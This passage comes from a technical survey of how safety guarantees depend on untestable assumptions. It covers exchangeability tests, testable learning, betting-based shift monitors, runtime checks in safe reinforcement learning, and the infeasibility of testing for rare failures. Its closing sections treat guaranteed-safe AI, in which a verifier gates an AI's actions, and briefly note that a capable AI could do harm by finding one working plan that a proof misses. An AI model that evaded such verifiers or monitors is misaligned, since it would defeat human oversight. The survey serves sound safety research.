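|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable by analysis | Number format, order of operations, code that samples training records | Inspect the program and the machine, or prove something about them | Mistakes in the analysis, and later changes to the software or hardware |
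| Testable by statistics | Exchangeability, some assumptions about the distribution of inputs | Run a test with a known false-alarm rate | Small or unusual violations, and data that have not arrived yet |
| Refutable but not confirmable | A model of how a car brakes, a claimed privacy bound | Look for an observation that contradicts it | Every situation that nobody has tried |
| Beyond the reach of the available data | A limit on how steeply an unknown function changes, no unobserved confounders, an attacker's future options | Use judgement, or collect a different kind of data | Whether the assumption is true |

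### How the classes differ

People can look up facts about the program and the machine it runs on because people built both. Anyone with the code can see whether it samples training records independently or shuffles them. If the order of operations varies between runs, nobody can look it up, but a proof can still cover every possible order.

Exchangeability cannot be observed directly, because it is a property of the process that produces the data. But many violations leave traces in the data, and a statistician can calculate how large a given kind of violation must be for a test to probably detect it. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, describe a violation that no test can reliably detect. The first flip in a long sequence comes from one coin, and all the others come from a coin with a different chance of heads, so only one flip carries any evidence of the difference.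 They therefore designed their test for more regular violations, such as flips that each depend on the one before.

If only the first of 99 calibration cases comes from a different distribution, conformal prediction loses at most one percentage point of coverage, according to a bound that Barber and colleagues proved. Coverage could fall to zero if the next case, the one being predicted, is the different one, and no test on the earlier cases could give a warning. Statistical tests can support exchangeability for data that have already arrived, but users have to assume that it will hold for later data.

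A model of a car's brakes is meant to hold on every road. A single wrong prediction refutes it, but correct predictions on dry roads can't confirm that it holds on ice. Statistical tests can't strictly confirm exchangeability either, but a statistician can quantify the violations a test would have missed. Nobody can calculate from dry-road data how badly the brake model might fail on ice.

An auditor who can only run a program can at most refute its claimed privacy bound, but one who has the source code may be able to prove it. Engineers can't prove an assumption about braking this way, because braking depends on the road, which isn't a program they can read.

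Two measurements could refute an assumed limit on a function's slope, but in safe learning the measurement that does so may well come from a crash. Hospital records can't reveal a confounder that was never recorded. A randomised trial would help, but it provides a different kind of data. There is no data on attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Testing only what a proof needs

Even when an assumption is impossible to test, a user may be able to test the part that the proof relies on. Computer scientists have developed this idea for halfspaces, which are simple classifiers that multiply each input number by a weight, add the results, and output "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

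When some of the training labels are wrong, in no particular pattern, the known fast algorithms can find a halfspace almost as accurate as the best one, but they assume that the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in every direction. *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) points out that it is unclear how a user could verify that such an algorithm has succeeded. If its halfspace gets 12% of the labels wrong, the best one might also get 12% wrong, or only 2%.

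No practical test can directly check that data are Gaussian if closeness is measured by total variation, the strictest measure of distance between distributions. If a computer rounds Gaussian numbers to fifty decimal places, their distribution becomes as far from Gaussian as this measure allows, even though the rounding wouldn't harm the classifier and no realistic sample would reveal it.

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, therefore pair the learning algorithm with a test that has to meet two conditions:

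- Whatever the distribution, it is unlikely that the test accepts the data and the learning algorithm then breaks its promise.
- If the inputs really are Gaussian, the test probably accepts.

The guarantee applies only when the test accepts, and it then holds whether or not the inputs are Gaussian.

The test compares the moments of the data with those of a Gaussian. Moments are averages of products of the inputs, such as the average of x², or of x multiplied by y. The learning algorithm fits a polynomial, and the average value of a polynomial depends only on moments. Suppose an input takes the value 0 two-thirds of the time, and √3 or −√3 one-sixth of the time each. Its distribution looks nothing like a bell curve, but its first five moments are exactly those of a standard Gaussian. A test that checks only those moments accepts it, and a proof that uses only those moments still holds.

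For halfspaces with n inputs and an error within ε of the best possible, Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that the test and the learning algorithm together take a number of steps of about

n^(1/ε⁴)

ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent. They report that later work reduced the exponent to about 1/ε², which matches the known limits for a broad family of algorithms. For a fixed ε this grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ, so theorists call it efficient, but it is far from practical. With 100 inputs, a test has to compare about 4.6 million moments if it goes up to products of four inputs, and about 47 trillion if it goes up to ten.

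For some other classifiers, testing the assumption takes far more computation than learning. In a monotone function, raising an input variable never turns a "yes" into a "no". If the inputs are uniformly distributed, algorithms can learn these functions in roughly 2^√n steps for a fixed accuracy, where n is the number of input variables. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any version with a valid test of that assumption needs a number of steps that grows exponentially in n. Ignoring constants, 100 variables would require about a thousand steps without the test and about 10³⁰ with it.

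### Inputs from a new source

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) extends the method to data from a new source. Suppose one hospital has patient records with diagnoses, and a second hospital has records without diagnoses and wants a classifier for its own patients. The algorithm takes both sets of records and either rejects the second set or returns a classifier. If it returns one, the classifier's error at the second hospital is probably at most ε. If the records at both hospitals have the same distribution, the algorithm probably returns a classifier.

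One of their methods can be illustrated with two measurements per patient. Suppose a straight line through the centre of the data separates the sick from the healthy, and the training data fix its direction to within one degree either way. The lines that are still possible classify every patient the same way, except those in two thin wedges along the boundary. About 1% of the first hospital's patients are in the wedges. The algorithm measures what share of the second hospital's patients are there too. If it is 0.5%, the classifier can be wrong about at most 0.5% of the second hospital's patients. If it is 30%, the algorithm rejects.

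When the line can be far from the centre, this method alone may need an exponential number of samples. Klivans and colleagues combine it with comparing moments and prove that this takes about d^(log(1/ε)) steps for d inputs, again leaving out a constant in the exponent. Comparing moments alone would need an exponent of about 1/ε². For an ε of 1%, the exponent is about 5 for the combined method and 10,000 for moments alone.

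The theorem assumes that the same line separates the sick from the healthy at both hospitals, but it assumes nothing else about the second hospital's patients. If a new strain of a disease produces different symptoms, the records could look the same as before while the right diagnoses change. The algorithm would accept, and its classifier would be wrong. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) also states that without labels from the new source, the task is possible only if the old and new labels are suitably related.

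Klivans and colleagues also prove that, up to a constant factor, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error much below λ. Here λ is the lowest sum of error rates at the two hospitals that any single classifier in the family can achieve. But λ depends on the second hospital's diagnoses, so nobody can calculate it from the available records.

The definition also doesn't require an algorithm to accept unless the two distributions are identical, so an algorithm could reject every hospital whose patients are slightly older and still meet the definition. The algorithm also accepts or rejects all the records together. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) compares this approach with models that can decline to answer for individual cases.

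### A bet against exchangeability

Monitoring can continue after a system goes into use, but repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. With an independent test each day and a 5% false-alarm rate per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is over 99%. A betting game avoids this problem. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard version for conformal prediction.

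After each new case, a program calculates a p-value, which is roughly the share of errors so far that are at least as large as the new one. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and earlier ones don't help to predict later ones. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. A bet on small p-values, which signal unusually large errors, changes her wealth by this rule:

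new wealth = old wealth × (1.5 − p)

Her wealth grows by 40% if p is 0.1 and shrinks by 40% if p is 0.9. When p is evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1, so her expected wealth can't grow.

Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has 100. In a fair game with no borrowing, no stopping rule can raise her expected wealth above 1. Her chance of reaching 100 is therefore at most 1%, since a higher chance would put her expected wealth above 0.01 × 100 = 1. Likewise, a monitor that raises an alarm when wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever doing so while the data stay exchangeable.

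The share of alarms that are real can still be far below 99%. If a company monitors 1,000 systems and only ten of them ever undergo a shift, it could see ten real alarms and about ten false ones.

The courier company example from the discussion of conformal prediction shows how long detection takes. The errors in the company's predicted delivery times follow a bell curve until roadworks double their spread. With a large calibration set, the gambler's wealth then typically grows by about 16% per delivery, so it takes about 32 deliveries to go from 1 to 100. By then, about 13 of the 32 delivery times would have fallen outside their 90% ranges, instead of the expected three.

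That calculation assumes she starts betting when the roadworks begin. If she had made the same bet on 100 ordinary deliveries first, her wealth would typically have fallen to about 0.01, and detection would take about twice as long. Prinster and colleagues therefore use a strategy that keeps redistributing her wealth among betting on small p-values, betting on large ones and not betting.

### Alarms for harmful shifts only

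A test of exchangeability also reacts to harmless changes. In one of Prinster and colleagues' experiments with medical spending data, a shift raised coverage above its target, and the standard test still raised an alarm. Their method, WATCH, first reweights the calibration cases to adjust for a change in the inputs, as weighted conformal prediction does. It then tests the reweighted version, and evidence against that version accumulates if the reweighting is wrong or if the relation between inputs and answers has changed. WATCH raised no alarm in the spending experiment. In a test with brightened photographs, it raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe.

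Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test directly whether a model's error rate has risen by more than the user will tolerate. Suppose a classifier's error rate on old data is at most 11%, allowing for sampling error, and the user will tolerate an increase of five percentage points. The monitor updates a lower confidence limit on the error rate in use as results arrive, and raises an alarm when this limit passes 16%. The limit stays valid however often the user looks at it, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level. This guarantee holds even if the data keep drifting.

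Prinster and colleagues compared the two approaches on shifts that changed the relation between inputs and answers. They used two false-alarm rules. The strict rule allowed at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the looser one allowed a false alarm every 20,000 cases on average. The table gives the average number of cases between the shift and the alarm:

| Data | WATCH, strict rule | Tracking lost coverage, strict rule | WATCH, looser rule | Tracking lost coverage, looser rule |
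|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times faster under the strict rule. Under the looser rule, it had a clear advantage only on the superconductor data, so a user who can accept an occasional false alarm loses little speed by looking only for harm. However, the version of the rival method shown here takes far more computing time. These are controlled experiments with artificial shifts, so delays in a real hospital or business could be quite different.

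The main theorem in WATCH requires that the order of past cases carry no extra information about the next one, but the first four versions of the paper omitted this condition. A counterexample with three observations shows that the theorem is false without it. Analysis can reveal a missing condition, but the researchers found this one only after four versions, when they used an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory. Their experiments are unaffected because the condition holds automatically in the setting they tested.

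Both methods in the table need the true labels soon after the model makes its predictions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a method that needs no labels, but the proof that it detects harmful shifts depends on assumptions about the shift and the true labels. Developers have even less information before deployment. The COVID-19 supply-chain study used a model's dependence on one input as an early warning, but this measure missed some of the losses.

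Researchers have begun to apply such monitors to newer AI systems. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that a monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 test streams containing a shift, after about 40 steps on average in the faster version. Its main weakness was false alarms, which it raised in 106 cases, either before the shift or on a matching stream without one. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes a betting-based monitor that learns which kind of change to bet on. The study used data from a deployed clinical AI scribe, among other sources, and found that as few as 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms effectively.

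### Checking a model while the system runs

A delay of 100 cases may be acceptable for delivery times, but a car that travels at 20 m/s and checks its surroundings ten times a second would cover 200 metres during that delay. Robots and vehicles need faster checks. A precise model of their movements makes these possible, because a single observation can contradict the model.

In 2019, Fulton and Platzer, in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method around such checks. It starts with several models of the environment, each with a controller that has been proved safe for that model, and then repeats these steps:

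1. Find the actions that are safe under every remaining model.
2. Choose one of them and carry it out.
3. Compare the result with what each model allows, and discard any model that the result contradicts.

Suppose a car has three models of its brakes, in which full braking slows it by 8, 6 or 2 m/s². At 20 m/s it has to stay 100 metres from any obstacle, the stopping distance under the weakest brakes. On a clear stretch of road, the car brakes fully and slows by 6 m/s². This rules out the other two models, so the car can now come within 33 metres of an obstacle. One version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm favours actions that help to rule models out.

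The theorem guarantees that the system never enters an unsafe state if one of the original models is accurate and at least one action is always safe under all the remaining models. In a simulated cruise control test, the car's acceleration differed from the command by an unknown factor that stayed constant during each run, as the theorem requires. Over 1,000 training runs, the method had no safety violations and 204 fewer crashes than an earlier method, which offered no guarantee when its model was wrong.

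Now suppose the car drives onto ice, where the brakes achieve only 2 m/s². It has already discarded the right model. When an obstacle appears 33 metres ahead, the car brakes, and the result contradicts its last model. The check has worked, but the car needs 100 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 2 × 33.3) ≈ 16 m/s

The detection came too late because only hard braking reveals how strong the brakes are. A car that tested its brakes regularly, or kept the icy model all winter, would have had a better chance.

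Many designs respond to a failed check by switching to a fallback, such as an emergency stop. The fallback must work even when the main model is wrong, so it needs assumptions of its own. An emergency stop assumes that the brakes still work well enough, so it can't be relied on if weak brakes caused the alarm. It also assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't true for an aircraft in flight or a car on a railway crossing. When the check detects a problem, the system must also still be in a state from which the fallback can succeed. To guarantee this, engineers need a limit on how much can go wrong before the check reacts, which is another assumption about the environment.

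A wrong sensor reading can contradict the accurate model, and once the system discards that model, the theorem no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer provide a way to add noise terms to a model and adjust its controller and proof to match. The check then tolerates more sensor noise, but takes longer to rule out wrong models.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Instead of checking assumptions one by one, engineers could run the whole system many times and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a system completes n trials without failing, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most

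3/n

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use.

In 1993, Butler and Finelli applied this kind of reasoning to software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, so an engineer testing one copy can expect to wait over a million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait is still 114 years.

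Engineers could also try to fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell steeply with each repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target failure rate after 23 repairs. But finding the last of these faults would take about 340,000 years because it would appear so rarely. For the other five programs in the experiment, the estimated time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

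Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with an earlier opinion. If an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure. An engineer would have to observe a billion hours without failure to have the same confidence in a billion more.

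Rare failures also limit what monitoring can do. If a system's failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, a monitor that counts failures will take 10,000 cases on average to record the first one. If each failure is a fatal accident, the monitor can't detect the rise until a fatal accident has happened.

### Evidence from before the tests

Other statisticians reply that engineers seldom start with no opinion, because their design methods, proofs and experience with similar systems are also evidence. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby (2014) argues that careful development mainly supports confidence that software has no faults, and that a low probability of failure follows from that confidence.

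Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a program has no faults, but have no idea how often it would fail if it did have one. A cautious calculation puts the other 10% on a failure rate just above the target, where faults are hardest to detect. To become 95% confident that the rate is at most one in a million, the engineers need this many trials without a failure:

| Earlier confidence that there are no faults | Trials needed |
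|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 million |
| 80% | 1.6 million |
| 90% | 750,000 |
| 94% | 190,000 |

If the engineers start out 50% confident, the number required is barely below the usual three million. At 94% it is much lower, but they already believe almost everything they want to prove.

That earlier confidence needs its own justification. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous projects. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes give 86%, and 15 give 94%. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure the resemblance.

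Assuming that software is probably perfect is also the wrong starting point for machine learning. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that nobody can expect a self-driving car's software to be free of faults. Assessors can start instead from a claim such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand", an example from *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Many beliefs about the failure rate are consistent with such a claim, and this method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

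The claim has to be stricter than the target. In the example above, if the engineers were 90% confident of a rate below one in ten million, they would need about 830,000 trials, only slightly more than with 90% confidence in perfection. If they were 90% confident only of meeting the target, the least favourable opinion would put 90% probability on a rate just below the target and 10% on a rate just above it. Successful trials could hardly distinguish these two rates, so the engineers' confidence would stay near 90% however long they tested.

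*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high confidence before road testing begins could make the required testing feasible. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company gathers evidence gradually by deploying its vehicles in stages. Early stages limit the risk, and each period of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next. The public still bears some risk while the evidence accumulates.

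It is also hard to be confident in an argument with many parts. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines structured arguments that an advanced AI system is safe. For a seven-element fragment of such an argument to reach 95% confidence overall, each element needs 99.3%. The same arithmetic applies to a theorem with seven uncertain assumptions if the total doubt is the sum of the doubts about each assumption.

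When neither tests nor earlier evidence is enough, engineers can require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention draft guidance for British nuclear plants that barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection.

Faster computers have since made it possible to simulate far more tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that the simulator and the program that judges the results then become sources of doubt. They also argued that the limit of what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence, so no fixed number marks it. Proof tools had improved too, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Such records would give engineers a better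 basis than guesswork for estimating the probability that the assumptions behind a new proof are true.

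## Guaranteed-safe AI and the need for an accurate world model

The guarantees described so far cover one component or one task, such as an image classifier or a car's emergency braking. Some researchers want proofs for AI systems that could do far more damage, including systems more intelligent than people. In an early proposal, *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro suggested building a system from simple parts that each come with a proof, starting with the sensors and processors, and checking its behaviour against the laws of physics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) placed this idea in a wider family of methods, which it named. Tegmark and Omohundro were co-authors, along with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

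Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. Evaluators spent months studying ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper compares this situation with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Engineers achieve this reliability without proofs by combining their theory with large safety margins and regular inspections.

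Under the proposal, the AI suggests an action, which goes ahead only if a verifier approves it. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it works, because the verifier should reject dangerous actions.

### A power station with a proof

Suppose a town gets its electricity from a small gas power station and from a line to the national grid. The line can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW). An AI decides how much the power station should produce each hour. The three parts of the proposal might then look like this:

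- The world model describes the load on the line as the town's demand minus the power station's output. It puts demand in the next hour between 80 and 110 MW.
- The specification requires that the line never carries more than 100 MW.
- The verifier checks the AI's plan against every level of demand that the model allows.

If the AI proposes to produce 5 MW, the line might have to carry 110 − 5 = 105 MW, so the verifier rejects the plan. If the AI proposes 15 MW, the line carries at most 95 MW, and the verifier issues a certificate.

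The model could also contain probabilities. If demand in the model exceeds 110 MW in at most one hour in 10,000, the verifier can prove that a plan to produce 10 MW overloads the line no more often than that.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts more generally:

m(s, a) = the set of probability distributions over what may follow action a in state s

ψ(π, m) = a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well policy π meets the specification in model m

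V(π, m) = the verifier's calculation or estimate of ψ(π, m)

For the power station, ψ could be the probability that the line never overloads. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result is within a permitted range. The model can return several distributions because its designers may not know which one is right.

None of these expressions refers to the real power station. In the terms that Li and colleagues use, they describe an abstract guarantee. The link to reality is a separate condition in the definition, which requires the model to cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the specification. The whole argument for safety then has four premises:

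1. The world model covers every effect of the AI's actions that matters to the specification, and it doesn't understate the risk of those effects.
2. The specification rules out everything that people would consider unacceptable harm.
3. The verifier has correctly proved that, in the model, the AI breaks the specification with probability at most p.
4. The system in use matches the one in the proof, and it affects the world only through actions that the verifier has approved.

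If all four premises are true, the AI causes unacceptable harm with probability at most p. If a heatwave pushes the town's demand to 120 MW, premise 1 is false. The plan to produce 15 MW still has a valid certificate, but the line has to carry the remaining 105 MW.

### How much the proposal demands

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if someone built it successfully. They describe six levels of world model:

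| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't look inside |
| 2 | A learned source of cause-and-effect models, which people test against known scientific models |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
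| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

One system can combine several levels. Its designers might describe the sensors very rigorously and use a weaker model for the people around it.

Specifications run from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete description of everything people might want in every situation). The limit on the power line is at level 3, which covers hand-written rules for limited properties.

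Verifiers run from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels are tests and automated searches for failures. At level 8, a search can stop after a finite time with a known limit on how much it leaves uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider levels 8 to 10 necessary for strong guarantees. Even level 10 doesn't require the probability of failure to be zero. A controller that provably overloads the line in at most one hour in 10,000 could qualify.

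### Can a model be accurate enough?

Critics with experience of formal verification object that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions, and that nobody can describe most of the physical world in enough detail. Engineers who formally checked the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars could rule out certain bugs, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. Self-driving cars don't come with proofs that they will never crash, although such a proof would be very valuable to the manufacturer.

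Living things are even harder to model. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect people, a program might have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell's life. Simulating the body would also require data about its starting state. When another team mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data took up 1.4 petabytes, enough to fill about 1,400 one-terabyte laptops.

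In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the framework only shifts the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer researchers to spend that time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

### Wide margins and missing causes

Supporters reply that an inexact model can still be safe to use, but it has to over-approximate the world, meaning that it must allow everything that can really happen. The power station's model could put demand anywhere between 80 and 130 MW. This would cover the heatwave, but the station would have to produce at least 30 MW at all times instead of 10. The shields that cover a set of models have the same drawback.

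A wider range also helps only with quantities that are in the model. Power lines can carry less in hot weather, and the designers might have forgotten this. Suppose the line's capacity drops to 90 MW on a day when demand is 125 MW. The station produces 30 MW as required, so the line carries 95 MW and overloads. Demand stayed within the wider range, but the model treated the capacity as fixed. The robot-arm filter that Wilkinson and colleagues tested had a similar gap when its model left out the object in the gripper.

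For the virus, supporters suggest a model much simpler than a human body. A program would check whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus couldn't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. This is a good example of over-approximation, and it counters the claim that only a simulation of the whole body would be enough. But the check wouldn't show that the DNA is harmless, since DNA can also encode a toxin. The program's model of proteins would still have to be right about every way into a cell.

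Dalrymple and colleagues also apply over-approximation to people. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable, so they suggest that a model should allow a whole set of possible behaviours. This could work for the town, where the only human behaviour that matters is how much electricity people use, and the wires limit that. It would work badly for a chatbot, because if the model allows readers to do anything with an answer, the verifier can prove almost no answer harmless. Some supporters of the approach accept that it is a poor fit for chatbots.

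### A number for the model's errors

Another reply is that the proof can take doubts about the model into account. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a plan is provably safe in the model for n steps, then the plan is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the power station's AI makes a decision every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees a safe year with a probability of only 90%. The true probability may be higher, because many errors in the model would do no harm. A 99.9% guarantee would require an ε of about one in 100 million.

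Evidence for such a small ε is hard to find. The usual rule is that n successful trials support a failure rate of at most 3/n, so to support a rate of one in a million, the engineers would need about three million decisions without an error in the model, which would take almost 29 years of operation. To support one in 100 million, they would need nearly 3,000 years. They could run trials at many power stations at once, but a heatwave might make all the models wrong on the same day, so the trials wouldn't be independent.

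Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and then verifying it again. The system makes 288 decisions a day, so with an ε of one in a million the formula limits the risk for one day to about 0.03%. Over 365 days the limit is back at 10%, unless the engineers use the daily checks to improve the model.

### Narrow tasks and backup systems

Supporters can also choose tasks that need only a small world model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably work only in approved places. Proving these properties is much more realistic than proving that an AI will never harm anyone, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect it to be useful even if their more ambitious ideas fail.

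Bak and Tran could find collisions under ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, only by adding a model of how the aircraft move, which supports the case for world models. But their model left out intruders that turn, which shows how difficult it is to model even a narrow task.

Supporters also often recommend applying guaranteed-safe AI to supply chains. The prediction sets that Lee tested on supply-chain records failed badly on some tasks during the pandemic. Lee's models learned patterns from past orders. A careful model of warehouses and lorries might have held up better, but it would still need some assumption about what customers and suppliers do in a crisis.

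The paper's own examples go well beyond narrow tasks. A medical diagnosis system would need a model of the human body and of environmental causes of disease. A "climate agent" would propose ways to stabilise the climate, with a proof that they wouldn't damage ecosystems. One could reasonably reply that guaranteed-safe AI can stick to well-understood tasks, but applications like these would then have to wait until the science is much better.

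Finally, a system can monitor its surroundings and hand control to a backup when the model's predictions fail. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this, noting that operators can't just switch off a self-driving car's controller while the car is moving. Some designs therefore let the AI do anything that leaves the backup able to recover, so the verifier has to look only a few steps ahead. But the verifier still needs a model to determine whether the backup can recover, and that model can be wrong, as in the earlier example of the car that detects the ice only when it brakes.

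### Do all safety methods need a world model?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They argue that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other method.

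The first half of this reply is persuasive. A tester who expects future users to behave like past ones is also making an assumption, often without writing it down. Outsiders can challenge a written model, and Dalrymple and colleagues hope regulators and the public will. The second half depends on what "ensure" means. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. Long experience gave them good evidence about its common side effects, but not a proof. Such evidence might justify using an AI system when a failure would be minor. It can't support a failure rate of one in a billion, but a proof can't either if people have only moderate confidence in its world model.

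The paper also argues that an AI capable enough to threaten humanity must be able to carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI could do harm with a model that is too incomplete for a safety proof. It needs to find only one plan that works, and it can correct that plan when something unexpected happens, while a proof has to cover every way the AI could cause harm. Even if an AI did contain an excellent model of the world, people might not be able to extract or check it.

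### Proofs that consider many theories

A program could consider many models instead of relying on one, and use Bayesian statistics to track how probable each one is. It starts with a probability for each model, then raises the probability of models that predict the data well and lowers the others. Bengio and colleagues used this idea in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) to derive limits on the risk of an action when nobody knows which model is true.

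Suppose the power station's AI wants to run a transformer above its normal load for an hour. After studying the data, the program has three theories about the transformer:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of failure if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Good condition | 90% | 0.1% |
| Worn | 9.9% | 2% |
| Cracked | 0.1% | 40% |

The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is about 0.33%. But if the transformer is actually worn, the real risk is six times that average. A cautious program therefore uses the highest risk among the theories that are still plausible.

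The program needs a rule for when a theory stops being plausible. Let P₀ be the probability that the true theory had at the start, and Pₜ its probability after t observations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Pₜ ≥ δ × P₀ at every time t

If the theory is true, the ratio P₀/Pₜ behaves like the wealth of the gambler who bets against exchangeability, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This holds even when the observations depend on each other.

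If the three theories started with equal probabilities and δ is 1%, the true theory should stay above 0.01 × 1/3, or 0.33%. The cracked-transformer theory is at 0.1%, so the program can drop it and put the risk at no more than 2% with 99% confidence. If the program had started with 1,000 equally likely theories and reached almost the same probabilities, the limit would be 0.001%. It would then have to keep the cracked-transformer theory, so the highest risk would be 40% and it would block the action. Considering more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but it also makes the program more likely to block actions.

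### When every theory is wrong

The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list. If it isn't, the probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so the program can become almost certain of a false theory. Suppose the transformer has a 30% chance of failing in a heatwave, but every theory on the list ignores the weather. After thousands of mild days, the program might be nearly sure that the risk is 0.1%, and more data from mild days would only increase its confidence. It would then approve the overload during a heatwave, when the true risk is 30%.

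The limit on risk also holds without an exactly true theory, as long as some theory on the list predicts at least as much danger as there really is and remains plausible. But when all the theories are imperfect, the data can make that theory implausible. For example, one theory might include the danger of heat but be slightly worse at predicting the transformer's temperature on ordinary days. If each hour of data shifts the odds by 1% towards a rival that ignores this danger, the odds will shift by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, in 1,000 hours, and the program will drop the only theory that could have prevented the accident.

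A very long list may not solve this, because exact Bayesian calculations are usually too demanding for a computer, as Dalrymple and colleagues note. They suggest training neural networks to pick theories at random in proportion to their probability. With enough training, the network should come close to the correct probabilities for the theories it can express, but it can still easily miss rare ones. If it picks 1,000 theories, there is a 37% chance that the cracked transformer, with its probability of 0.1%, isn't among them.

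People can also check whether the network gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. This check would reveal a known effect of heat that the network had overlooked, but not a danger that no scientist has described.

### LawZero

Bengio has since started a nonprofit, LawZero, to build a system called Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero launched in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors. A non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describes a highly intelligent system that would have no goals of its own and would try to understand the world without preferring one outcome to another.

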